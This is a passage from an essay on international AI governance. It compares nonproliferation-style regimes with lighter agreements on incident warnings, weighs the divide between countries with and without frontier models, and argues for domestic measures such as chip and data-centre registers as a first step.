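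Critics of the nuclear model would start with agreements that require less trust and less consensus about the danger. Klyman and Piliero prefer limits on behaviour, such as the 1972 agreement under which American and Soviet warships avoided dangerous manoeuvres near each other. Neither navy had to give up any ships. Klyman and Piliero suggest that countries could similarly warn each other about AI incidents or the start of large training runs. Horowitz and Kahn would build on bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for a technology that almost every country uses. Such measures would probably reduce accidents and misunderstandings, but they would not stop a government or group determined to build something dangerous, which is what nonproliferation tries to do.

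### Haves and have-nots

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty divides countries into those that may keep nuclear weapons and those that may not. India refused to join partly for this reason, and Indian officials called the arrangement nuclear apartheid. The five recognised nuclear powers still have their weapons, although the treaty, in force since 1970, commits them to negotiate disarmament. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026.

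An AI nonproliferation regime could divide countries more deeply than the nuclear one. A country that gives up the bomb can still have nuclear electricity, but giving up the most capable AI may also mean giving up economic growth and scientific research. A council led by the United States and China would decide on its behalf. Surveys suggest that people in India, South Africa and Brazil favour international rules for AI, but none of the surveys included a question about rules that would bind only some countries.

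O'Keefe proposes sharing the benefits of AI through cheap access to frontier models, help adapting them to local needs, or cash. He acknowledges that many people in poorer countries think the IAEA's programmes for sharing nuclear technology have fallen short, and wants those countries to help design the new ones. But a country could take the chips and weights and then leave the agreement. Providers could avoid this by keeping the models on their own servers and selling access, just as it is safer to supply reactor fuel than centrifuges. The recipients would then depend on a provider who could cut them off, so they might reasonably want models of their own.

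### Rules at home first

The way safeguards work supports LaRoche and Panda's view that domestic rules should come first. The IAEA starts with the uranium accounts that a government has collected from its own plants, and checks them. So an international inspector of AI would need national records of chips and large training runs. The American state laws in force require safety plans and incident reports, but no inventory of chips.

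Domestic rules can also show other countries that a government means what it says. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of nuclear weapons while it was still making and testing them, which gave the Soviet Union reason to doubt its sincerity. American negotiators who asked China to limit its AI companies today would have a similar difficulty, because no federal law limits American ones.

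O'Keefe identifies a weakness in the argument for starting with domestic regulation. Governments that compete for investment are tempted to loosen their rules, and a country that regulates alone may move the danger elsewhere. Some domestic measures largely avoid this problem. A register of large data centres would cost companies little, help the government find stolen or smuggled chips, and be useful even if no treaty followed.
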